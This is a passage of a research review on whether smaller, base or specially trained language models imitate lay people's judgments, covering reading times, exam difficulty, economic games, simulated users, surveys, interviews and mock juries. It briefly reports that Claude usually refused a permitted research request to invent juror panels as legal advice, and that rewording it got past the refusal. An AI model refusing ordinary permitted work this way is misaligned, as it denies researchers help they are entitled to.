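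A more specific reason for the differences may be the categories each model emphasized. Two fifths of Llama 70B's items were about attributes, which the annotators seldom mentioned. Qwen3 32B had the highest fidelity and came closest to the annotators' emphasis on relationships. But Llama 8B hardly mentioned relationships, so its advantage over Llama 70B didn't come from sharing the annotators' main concern.

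The human lists were a fairly loose standard too. Three annotators made them, and on average only 59 percent of one annotator's items matched another's. The task also has no correct answers, so it can't show whether a smaller model makes the same mistakes as people.

### Predicting how fast people read

The most extensive evidence in favour of smaller models comes from research on reading. People read a word faster when they can predict it from the words before it. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, which researchers convert into *surprisal*:

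surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

Researchers then check how much surprisal improves a statistical prediction of reading times that already accounts for simpler influences, such as word length. In early studies, models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted reading times better, but more recent studies found the opposite.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used two datasets, one recording how long 181 people took to read each word of ten stories and the other recording the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size. These were all base models,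 so post-training cannot explain the result.

The larger models went wrong mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the models predicted. A large model predicts "Presley" after "Elvis" with near certainty, and it predicts many rarer names almost as well. In the most affected groups of nouns and adjectives, the largest model in a family typically gave the words at least four times the probability that the smallest did.

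This evidence comes closer to showing shared errors than any of the simulations do, because it compares the model with readers word by word. The smaller model is worse at prediction overall, but the words it predicts poorly match more closely the ones readers have difficulty with, particularly when predicting them takes wide knowledge.

However, the amount of training text may matter more than model size. Oh and Schuler (2023) varied the two separately in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. Most models of current sizes predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and got worse with further training. Models still needed to be a certain size, so the smallest possible model would not be the best.

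Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the decline to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. Models also retain rare facts after seeing them only a few times, and can retrieve the exact wording of text from thousands of words earlier. Limiting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions fit reading times better.

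Oh and Linzen also describe a finding that training models on some biology and physics textbooks improved predictions of how people with expertise in those subjects read. Too much of this training made the predictions worse, even for those readers.

Small models seem to share readers' difficulty predicting uncommon words, but not the limits of human memory for sentence structure. Readers struggle with the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of who did what. According to Oh and Schuler's 2022 paper, GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fails to predict how much readers slow down at the main verb of such sentences.

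Two later studies give reasons not to apply the reading results to slower judgments. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading speed mostly depends on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They tracked three families of models through training and found that, in each family, the more closely a model's predictions resembled these word-pair statistics, the better it predicted how long readers first looked at a word (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99).

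Michaelov and Levy suggest that this is because readers usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, which leaves little time to use the full meaning of the preceding text. More powerful models better predict some other signs of language processing, including a brain response that peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word appears.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found that larger models also contain the simpler predictions. A model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers normally use only the last layer's output. Kuribayashi and colleagues extracted predictions from every layer of 21 models. The best inner layers of the larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller models did.

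On one set of stories, predictions from the first fifth of a model's layers improved the fit to reading times more than three times as much as predictions from the last fifth. The last layers did far better when people read the same stories in a task that made them choose each next word from two candidates. Rating two chatbot answers takes much longer than either task, so a good match to reading speed is weak evidence that a small model would rate answers as people do.

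### Artificial students

A good proxy for a student should find the same exam questions hard as the student does. If models could do this, test developers could estimate the difficulty of new questions without trying them out on hundreds of people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones. It also describes ten models that systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions.

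*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to answer at the level of students in a given school grade. The instruction changed the models' performance, but the most capable models were especially bad at suppressing their knowledge.

Larger models generally do better at a different task, estimating difficulty. Li and colleagues' work on exam questions (a different team from the one behind SP-ABCBench) already showed this, but comparing models of the same family makes it clearer. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's estimates and real difficulty, averaged over four exams.

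| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o (mini and full) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 (mini and full) | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Li and colleagues also had their models take the exams as a class of students would, and calculated each question's difficulty from which models got it wrong. Those difficulties matched the human ones even less well than the models' direct estimates did. The class included models as weak as Llama 2 7B, so mixing weak and strong models didn't produce a human pattern of mistakes. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes another mixed class that did somewhat better on questions from a database course, with difficulties that correlated with those for real students at 0.348.

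The best results for weaker models come from the simulated mathematics classrooms of Acquaye and colleagues, where Gemma models predicted difficulty better than Qwen and Llama models that were better at mathematics. But within the Gemma family, the smaller models did no better than the larger ones. In grade 4, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B both had a correlation of 0.69 with real success rates. In grade 12, the 27B model reached 0.78 and the 9B model 0.74. In grade 8, Gemma 3 27B reached 0.72 and Gemma 3 12B reached 0.70.

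Gemma 3 4B, the weakest of the ten models at mathematics, answered only 56 percent of the questions correctly when not playing a student. It wasn't one of the three top performers that Acquaye and colleagues combined to get their best results. Something other than weakness at mathematics, perhaps their training data or how they respond to role-play instructions, probably made the Gemma models better at this task.

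Acquaye and colleagues also checked whether simulated and real students favoured the same wrong answer. For example, many children might choose 0.6 for 0.3 × 0.2 because they misplace the decimal point. A good proxy would also choose 0.6 rather than another wrong answer.

The models' most popular wrong answer matched the students' on only 31 to 47 percent of questions, depending on the model. Chance would produce a match on 33 percent of questions with four options and 25 percent of those with five, so some models did little or no better than chance. Acquaye and colleagues give lower chance rates, 25 and 20 percent, because they count the correct option, which can't be the most popular wrong answer. The Gemma models could predict fairly well how many students would get a question wrong, but no model was good at predicting which mistake students would make.

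## Whether training and prompting matter more than size

A company's small and large chatbots usually differ in training as well as size, so if the small one imitates people better, its size may not be the reason. Developers of open models often publish both the base model and the post-trained one. These are the same size and share most of their training, so comparing them shows what post-training changes.

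### The same models before and after post-training

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, with between 135 million and 72 billion parameters. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game, each lasting several rounds:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects the other player's offers.
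- In persuasion (3,180 decisions), a seller who profits from every sale describes a product whose quality varies. The person decides whether to buy, 20 times in a row.
- In negotiation (1,182 decisions), a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The person can accept, refuse or trade with someone else.
- In the repeated matrix games (3,900 decisions), 195 people played ten rounds each of two classic games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

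The opponents were language models, though players in the first three games did not know this. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far, then read the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They correlated these probabilities with people's actual decisions.

They left out a pair if either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on valid decisions, or if both had a correlation below 0.3. In the remaining 235 comparisons, the base model predicted people better 213 times and the post-trained model 22 times. Without the exclusions, base models still won 380 to 100, so the exclusions widened the gap but did not create it. The prompt format did not create it either, because base models won about five times as often as post-trained models whether both received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained models had learned.

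Post-trained models did better on simpler decisions. On 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, they won 57 comparisons to 14. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as one between a 60 percent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80 percent chance of $7 (otherwise $1). The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4.

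### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing normative models, which describe how people should behave, from descriptive models, which describe how they do behave. Raters prefer cooperative and fair answers, so post-training moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of. But in a long game, people also bluff and retaliate. Someone insulted by a low offer in the second round may reject a reasonable one in the third, and a model that has learned to favour fair behaviour will predict that they accept it.

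People follow game theory more closely in one-shot games, where there are no earlier rounds to react to. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

This explanation treats equilibrium play as behavior that raters approve of, but the two can conflict. When people play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, the equilibrium is for both to betray each other, which a rater who likes cooperation would be unlikely to approve of. Yet post-trained models predicted people better on those games too, by 57 to 14, so approval from raters can't fully explain the one-shot results. Shapira and colleagues mention another possible reason. Training data contain many textbook discussions of one-shot games, and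 post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. They rule out the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of people, because post-trained models should then have predicted people worse everywhere.

Post-training can also narrow the range of answers. When training combines a reward model with a penalty for drifting from the starting point, as InstructGPT's did, the ideal result is

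P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model correctly expects 60 percent of people to accept an offer and 40 percent to reject it. If the reward for accepting is one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. The model now expects 92 percent to accept. Nothing in the procedure asks whether 60 percent was right. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding in SimBench that post-training did the most harm on questions that divided people.

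However, the games are a poor guide to which model should rate chatbot answers. A rater chooses between two answers and moves on, which is closer to a one-shot decision than to ten rounds against the same opponent.

### How the gap changes with size

The base models' advantage grew with size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation between base and post-trained models rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. In negotiation it rose from 0.35 to 0.43, and in the repeated matrix games from 0.04 to 0.11.

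A widening gap could mean that larger base models predict people better or that larger post-trained models predict them worse. The correlations Shapira and colleagues published for each pair help distinguish these explanations. The table shows the bargaining results for two model families.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | −0.13 |
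| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Size made almost no difference to how well these base models predicted what people would do, while post-training removed nearly all of that ability. Of the post-trained Llama models, the one with 8 billion parameters was closer to people than the one with 70 billion, but neither was useful as a predictor, and the 70-billion-parameter base model did far better than both. A researcher who tested only the post-trained models would miss that comparison and might conclude that the smaller one was a better proxy because it was weaker.

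The pattern is less clear in some model families. Some base models also predicted bargaining badly (CodeLlama 13B had a correlation of −0.20), and the two versions in one OLMo pair tied at 0.43.

### Whether better assistants make worse simulated users

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) report in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants are worse at playing the user in tests of other chatbots. Real users make short, untidy requests and reveal what they want gradually, while an assistant playing a user tends to be clear and cooperative.

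The researchers compared small and large assistants on six measures. They also trained their own model, UserLM, on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's messages instead of the chatbot's.

| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 81.36 | 81.31 | 66.10 | 74.42 | 94.55 |
| Wording copied from instructions (lower is better) | 15.72 | 23.95 | 9.66 | 7.68 | 2.69 |
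| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 3.47 | 3.51 | 15.31 | 1.38 | 63.54 |
| Seeming human to an AI-text detector | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3.31 | 80.21 |
| Keeping to the user's role | 77.55 | 63.25 | 80.20 | 38.85 | 93.95 |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 54.95 | 78.05 | 88.70 | 70.95 | 94.65 |

Naous and colleagues write that the larger Llama model won on only one measure and GPT-4o on only two. In their table, however, the larger model scores better on three of the six measures in each family, although some of the margins are tiny. The table supports a weaker claim, that a stronger assistant is not reliably a better simulated user. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

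Training made a much larger difference. The 8-billion-parameter UserLM, which researchers trained to behave like a user, beat all four assistants on every measure. It also beat a 1-billion-parameter UserLM on every measure, so the larger model was better when both had this training.

Training a simulated user from a base model worked better than training one from an assistant. Among the models trained from assistants, the one with 8 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1 billion, with a perplexity of 27.25 compared with 18.45. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts real users' messages better. But base models weren't good simulated users without further training. Given a summary of what the user wanted, the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 40.86 on one set of conversations, compared with 36.29 for its post-trained version and 7.42 for UserLM.

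A more realistic simulated user could change a test's result. GPT-4o solved 74.6 percent of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they did not run the same tasks with real users. UserLM also often added requirements that weren't in the original tasks, which could have made them harder than they would be with a real user.

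*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test with real people. The researchers trained assistants through conversations with different simulated users, then had people use the assistants. Giving the simulated users personas produced better assistants, but training the simulated users on human conversations produced even better ones.

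### Predicting opinions after training on surveys

Surveys allow a more exact comparison between adding parameters and adding suitable training. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew's regular surveys of Americans. For each question, the models learned what share of each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or people earning under $30,000, chose each answer. The researchers then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys.

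The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers. The distance was 0.178 for a prediction that every answer was equally common, and 0.031 between the full group of respondents and a random sample of them.

| Model | Prompt only | After training on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
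| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

With a prompt alone, the largest model's answers were the closest to people's, and the smallest model did hardly better than treating all answers as equally common. Survey training helped the smallest model about twice as much as replacing it with the largest did, and it shrank the difference between the two from 0.035 to 0.012. A small model with this training therefore predicted opinions better than a model ten times its size without it, but the largest model was still slightly ahead when both had the training.

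The results were similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and for groups that were not in the training data. Training also taught the smallest model to use the description of the group. When the prompt named a level of education, the trained model's predictions were closer to the answers of people with that level than to those of other people, which was not true of the original model.

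Post-training also hurt performance here. Before survey training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave answers further from people's than the base model did, because it put most of its probability on a single option letter, such as A. Survey training helped it a great deal, but on the General Social Survey questions it still did significantly worse than the base model with the same training.

### Personas and interviews

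A researcher who needs lay answers can tell a capable model whom to imitate instead of choosing a weak model or retraining one. A persona prompt is the easiest way to do this.

Shapira and colleagues tested different prompts in bargaining and negotiation. A "naive" prompt described a player with no prior experience, and an "expert" prompt described a researcher in behavioural economics. Base models beat post-trained ones 101 to 5 with both the standard and expert prompts, and 104 to 5 with the naive prompt. Prompts describing a selfish player or one who followed gut feeling also barely changed the count. The naive prompt did not help post-trained models catch up, though it might have improved both kinds of model, since the counts record only which model in each pair did better.

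Much more detailed descriptions do help. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. For the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each person using different amounts of this information, without seeing the answers it had to predict.

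Given only demographic facts, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 60.4 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey. With a short self-description written by each participant, it predicted 59.7 percent. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, so neither kind of persona helped the model much in predicting individuals' answers. Accuracy rose to 69.4 percent with the interview and to 72.8 percent with both the interview and other survey answers. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time.

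Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to only about one in ten questions and provide a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. With only a random fifth of the interview, accuracy was still 67.1 percent.

The researchers also measured eight ways in which simulated groups tend to differ from real ones.

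| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Correlation between different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
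| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Seven of the eight distortions shrank by about half, and none disappeared. Simulated experiments still produced effects almost five times too large, so a researcher who used them to plan a real experiment would recruit far too few people.

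Excess rationality did not shrink in the five games, where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust and cooperate with others. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most. No version of the simulation predicted individual choices better than the average choice in each game did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people profess, which may not predict well what they do when money is at stake.

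Weaker models did not make better use of the interviews. For 50 of the participants, the researchers gave the same transcripts and prompt to a series of OpenAI models. GPT-4o mini predicted 59 percent of the survey answers, 6.8 points below the full-size model of its generation. GPT-5 mini predicted 66 percent, 2.0 points below its full-size counterpart, and GPT-6 Luna predicted 68 percent, 1.2 points below. The best of the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 70 percent.

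GPT-4o did have two advantages over Opus 5.5. When given only demographic facts, its answers varied almost as much as people's, whereas Opus 5.5's varied too little. When given interviews, it exaggerated experimental effects by a median factor of 3.3, compared with 5.2 for Opus 5.5. The two models had different prompts, which may explain these differences. If the models themselves are responsible, an older model may represent the variety in a group better but each person in it less accurately.

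The General Social Survey mostly asks people about their opinions and their own lives. Better predictions of their answers don't show that an interview would make a strong model overlook a medical error the person would miss.

### Training on human behaviour

Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. Given the interview and survey, it was right 69.0 percent of the time before training and 75.2 percent after, more often than Opus 5.5. But when the researchers trained and tested it with demographic facts alone, it was right only 62.2 percent of the time.

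Of the three ways to improve a simulation compared in this study, giving the model more information about the person helped most and using a more capable model helped least. Giving Opus 5.5 the interview and survey instead of demographics added 12.4 points. Training Qwen on other people's answers added 6.2, and replacing the untrained Qwen with Opus 5.5, a considerably stronger model, added 3.8. This comparison is rough, and the order might change with another survey or another pair of models.

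Other researchers have trained models on behaviour in general instead of on answers to particular questions. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur on the choices people made, trial by trial, in cognitive psychology experiments. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained only to predict choices can learn shortcuts that fail on new tasks. They trained their own model, Chiron, to predict people's choices, estimate psychological traits from people's writing, and reproduce the results of 63 published experiments.

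Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues reconstructed them. They took answers from various language models and edited as few as possible until each simulated group matched the published averages, spread and effects. They then trained Chiron on the same description of an experiment many times, each time with a different participant's answers as the target. This taught it to produce a range of answers instead of the single most likely one.

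The researchers tested Chiron on 15 further experiments and compared it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they had started from, and with three stronger models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chiron's average error in the standardised effect, d, was 0.224, compared with 0.798 for the original Qwen and between 1.254 and 3.895 for the stronger models. The stronger models' answers also matched the distribution of human answers less closely than Qwen's did.

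This is some of the best recent evidence for using a weaker model, but the stronger models come from other companies and differ from Qwen in training as well as capability. Ye and colleagues attribute the exaggerated effects to post-training and call the original Qwen a base model. Its name suggests otherwise, because it lacks the word "Base", which recent Qwen models have in their names if they have not been post-trained. If the original Qwen was also post-trained, the comparison cannot separate the effects of post-training and capability.

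The average error is also sensitive to a few extreme cases, because d grows without limit as the spread of answers approaches zero. All three stronger models had one comparison in which every simulated participant within a condition gave the same answer. The averages cover only 25 effects, so a few such cases could account for much of the difference.

The stronger models were slightly better than the original Qwen at predicting individual behaviour. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, they correctly predicted 39 to 42 percent of people's answers, compared with 38 percent for the original Qwen and 50 percent for Chiron. This resembles the difference between GPT-4o and Opus 5.5 in Park and colleagues' study, where the stronger model predicted individuals' answers more accurately but exaggerated effects more.

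Chiron's training also involved a trade-off. Across 53 statistical tests, Chiron identified 20 real effects and 14 cases with no significant effect in people. The other models identified 29 to 31 of the real effects but only two to five of the cases with no significant effect. Chiron was right about as often as they were overall, but it missed more real effects and raised fewer false alarms.

### Whether a model can set aside what it knows

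To guess the melting point of aluminium as a lay person would, a capable model must not give the correct figure and must make the kind of error that someone who never learned it would make.

Naous and colleagues' test of whether a model stays in the user's role measures only the first of these abilities. The model, playing the user, asks a multiple-choice question, for example about the nickname of the monster in *Beauty and the Beast*. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A user who needed help would presumably have no answer to give, so the test counts how often the model avoids giving one. GPT-4o avoided answering in only 39 percent of 2,000 conversations, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o mini.

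This result may show that GPT-4o was more inclined to help when asked, rather than that a stronger model failed to withhold its knowledge, because the test counts wrong answers as failures too. Most adults could also answer the questions, and the researchers had no figure for how often real users would have offered a guess. UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, avoided answering 94 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the assistant version of Llama of the same size. Whether a model withholds an answer therefore depends heavily on its training.

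The evidence on the second ability is less encouraging. Telling models to answer as weak students had little effect in Li and colleagues' exam study, and prompts about people's limited attention only slightly raised scores on security and privacy choices.

Training on human answers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. After Park and colleagues trained Qwen on participants' behaviour, its simulated players no longer favoured the choices that earned the most. Instead, they contributed too much, and nearly all made the same choice. Their average error fell to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for Opus 5.5 with the same interviews and surveys, but predicting the average choice for everyone would have given 0.28. The model had learned roughly what people do in these games, but not why one person gives away half the money and another keeps it all.

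## Simulated jurors and ordinary people's legal judgments

Legal decisions sometimes depend on what ordinary people think, whereas most uses of human raters treat lay opinion as a cheap substitute for expert opinion. Juries are deliberately made up of people without legal training, and judges often have to predict what such people would think. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) gives the example of a television advert that offered a fighter jet for seven million Pepsi points. A viewer asked for the jet, and a federal judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. The judge relied on personal impression, although Pepsi had aimed the advert at teenagers.

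Legal judgments also have a natural expert comparison group in lawyers, who have spent years studying rules that jurors hear about in a short instruction. If more capable models give more expert-like judgments, those judgments should be closer to lawyers', while a weaker model's might stay closer to jurors'.

The practical appeal of simulated jurors is mostly their lower price. Arbel cites industry estimates that a full mock trial with human jurors can cost $50,000 or more, which few litigants can afford. Some judges have already consulted models about ordinary language. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping under an insurance policy.

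### Verdicts in a sexual-assault trial

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave three models a mock trial that Fraser and colleagues had run with people in 2023. The human jurors were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* (2025). The case was an alleged sexual assault, and jurors read an eight-page transcript with instructions, opening and closing statements, and testimony. Four details varied:

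- The defendant was Black or White.
- He was a landscaper or a dentist.
- One person or five people accused him.
- The accuser reported the assault after 5, 20 or 35 years.

This 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 design gives 24 versions of the case. GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 trials. In each trial, the model gave a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

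The models rated guilt slightly more likely than the students did (an average of 64 compared with 59) but convicted in only 21 percent of trials, compared with 49 percent for the students. The students convicted this often even though their average probability was far below what lawyers usually mean by proof beyond reasonable doubt. The models applied that standard more strictly, and some of their answers included the point that a verdict of not guilty did not mean the defendant was innocent.

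The 21 percent figure averages three models with very different conviction rates. Sun and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that Claude convicted in at most about 1 percent of its trials, while the two OpenAI models convicted in roughly 30 percent. None of the three models had a conviction rate close to the students' rate.

The models' guilt ratings also varied much less than the students'. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for the students, depending on the version of the case. The models' figures pool all 24 versions, so they include variation caused by differences in the facts, and the true gap is even wider. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because Sun and colleagues describe no personas for the simulated jurors and ran Claude at a setting that made its answers less random than those of the OpenAI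 models.

The models showed some of the students' biases. Both groups convicted more often when the defendant was White rather than Black and when there were five accusers. The models' odds of conviction were 1.6 times as high for a White defendant and 18 times as high with five accusers. But the models also convicted more often when the defendant was a dentist or the accuser had reported after only five years, and neither detail had a robust effect on the students. These two effects were tiny, explaining at most about 2 percent of the variation in the models' guilt ratings. The models gave so many answers, with so little spread, that even a tiny effect was statistically significant, so the students might have shown the same effects in a larger sample.

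Before each verdict, the models answered questions such as how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed. They rated White defendants as more typical, which statistically explained part of the racial difference in guilt ratings. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can make its guilt rating fit an answer it has just given. The questions don't explain the low conviction rate, because GPT-4o and Claude convicted in 26 percent of trials in a pilot without them.

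In Sun and colleagues' study, a model's bias also depended on whether it was given one version of the case or both. When given one version at a time, the models convicted the dentist slightly more often than the landscaper. When o1 was given both versions together, it consistently rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. The single-version results are the better comparison with real jurors, who see only one version.

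### What people find reasonable

Arbel repeated three experiments on how people judge everyday legal questions, this time with models. The first was about negligence, which depends on whether someone took as much care as a reasonable person would. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand treats a person as negligent for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if an accident happens. In the original experiment by Jaeger, lay people largely ignored the cost. They cared about whether other people usually took the precaution.

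Each participant read descriptions of four accidents, which varied in whether the precaution was common or rare and whether it was cheap or expensive. Jaeger combined each participant's verdict and confidence in it into a 21-point negligence scale. Arbel gave the same accidents to 12 models and had each one play 117 people whose characteristics matched those of the American population. One persona was a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education, a moderate income and an IQ of 102.

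People's negligence ratings were 5 points higher when the precaution was common. The average model was much less sensitive to common practice, with ratings that shifted by 0.6 points without personas and 0.91 points with them. The closest model to people shifted by 4.6 points without personas, while the closest with personas shifted by 2.6 points.

The cost of the precaution had no significant effect on people or, for the most part, on the models. Arbel considers this a striking similarity, because textbooks emphasise cost, so a model that merely repeated them would have responded to it. But most of the models hardly responded to common practice either, and a model that responds weakly to every factor would show little effect of cost even if it had learned nothing about lay reasoning.

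The second experiment had both a lay and an expert panel. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had described a customer who discovers a recurring $2.99 charge. The seller had said and written that there would be no charge, but the fine print allowed it. The researchers asked 56 lay people and 55 people with legal training from Harvard and Yale whether the customer had consented, whether the charge was fair, and whether a court would enforce it. Compared with the legally trained group, lay people saw more consent and thought a court was more likely to enforce the charge. They seemed to believe that a signed contract binds the signer even when the seller has lied about it.

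Arbel had 12 models answer as 57 simulated people each, and checked whether each model's average fell within one standard deviation of either panel's.

| Question | Models within the lay range | Models within the lawyers' range |
|---|---|---|
| Would a court enforce the charge? | Most | A minority |
| Was the charge fair? | 6 | 8 |
| Did the customer consent? | About 4 | About 5 |

The models were closer to lay people on enforcement but not on the other two questions. The test is lenient, because one standard deviation on either side of the average typically includes about two thirds of a panel's members. The fairness question also doesn't distinguish the panels well, because lay people and lawyers didn't differ significantly on it and several models fell within both ranges.

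The third experiment, also by Sommers, concerned a shopper who buys a toy only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The shop assistant lies about what the toy is in one version, and about whether the purchase earns points in the other. Lay people said the lie about points would matter more to the shopper, yet they thought the shopper had consented more fully when the lie was about points.

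Arbel tested nine models, and his account implies that only two showed both halves of this pattern. This is weak evidence that those two had learned something subtle about consent. Each half is a choice between two orderings, so a model with firm but arbitrary opinions would match both about one time in four, and about two of nine such models would do so by chance. Arbel notes that he selected the best performers afterward, and he regards the result as exploratory.

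### Confessions that don't name the defendant

Several companies sell simulated jurors to trial lawyers. In 2025, Schweitzer and Salerno compared the predictions of commercial systems with people's decisions in two cases. According to the American law firm Holland & Hart, the researchers found that the predictions differed widely from the human decisions and from one another, and that even a single system was inconsistent.

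In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) describe their own attempt to build a system of simulated jurors. They first asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 to invent panels of 20 realistic jurors and have them judge some evidence. Claude usually refused, treating the request as one for legal advice, but replacing "juror" with "participant" often changed its answer.

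The models often invented implausible jurors, including a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ, and Michael Scott, the Scranton paper company manager from the television comedy *The Office*. Podcasters and activists were far too common. Harrington and Stillwell improved the panels by giving the models population statistics and discarding jurors who didn't fit, but the jurors' opinions still followed stereotypes, such as a Latina nurse who worried about discrimination and a White veteran who emphasised law and order.

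For the main experiment, they recruited about 1,200 American adults who were eligible for jury service. The jurors imagined a robbery trial with two defendants, George and William. George had confessed to the police, and the jurors were to assume they believed him. They rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely his statement made them to find William guilty. Each juror saw one of four versions:

- George said that he and William had committed the robbery.
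- George said that he and "the other person" had done it.
- A blank replaced the other person's name.
- George described planning the crime with a third man during a drive, and William later testified that he had been in the car but hadn't heard them.

These versions come from cases in which the US Supreme Court had to decide how directly jurors would take a confession to accuse the other defendant. Harrington and Stillwell then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 each real juror's sex, ethnicity, political party, income and education, and had the models answer as that juror.

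| | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Giving everyone the human average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

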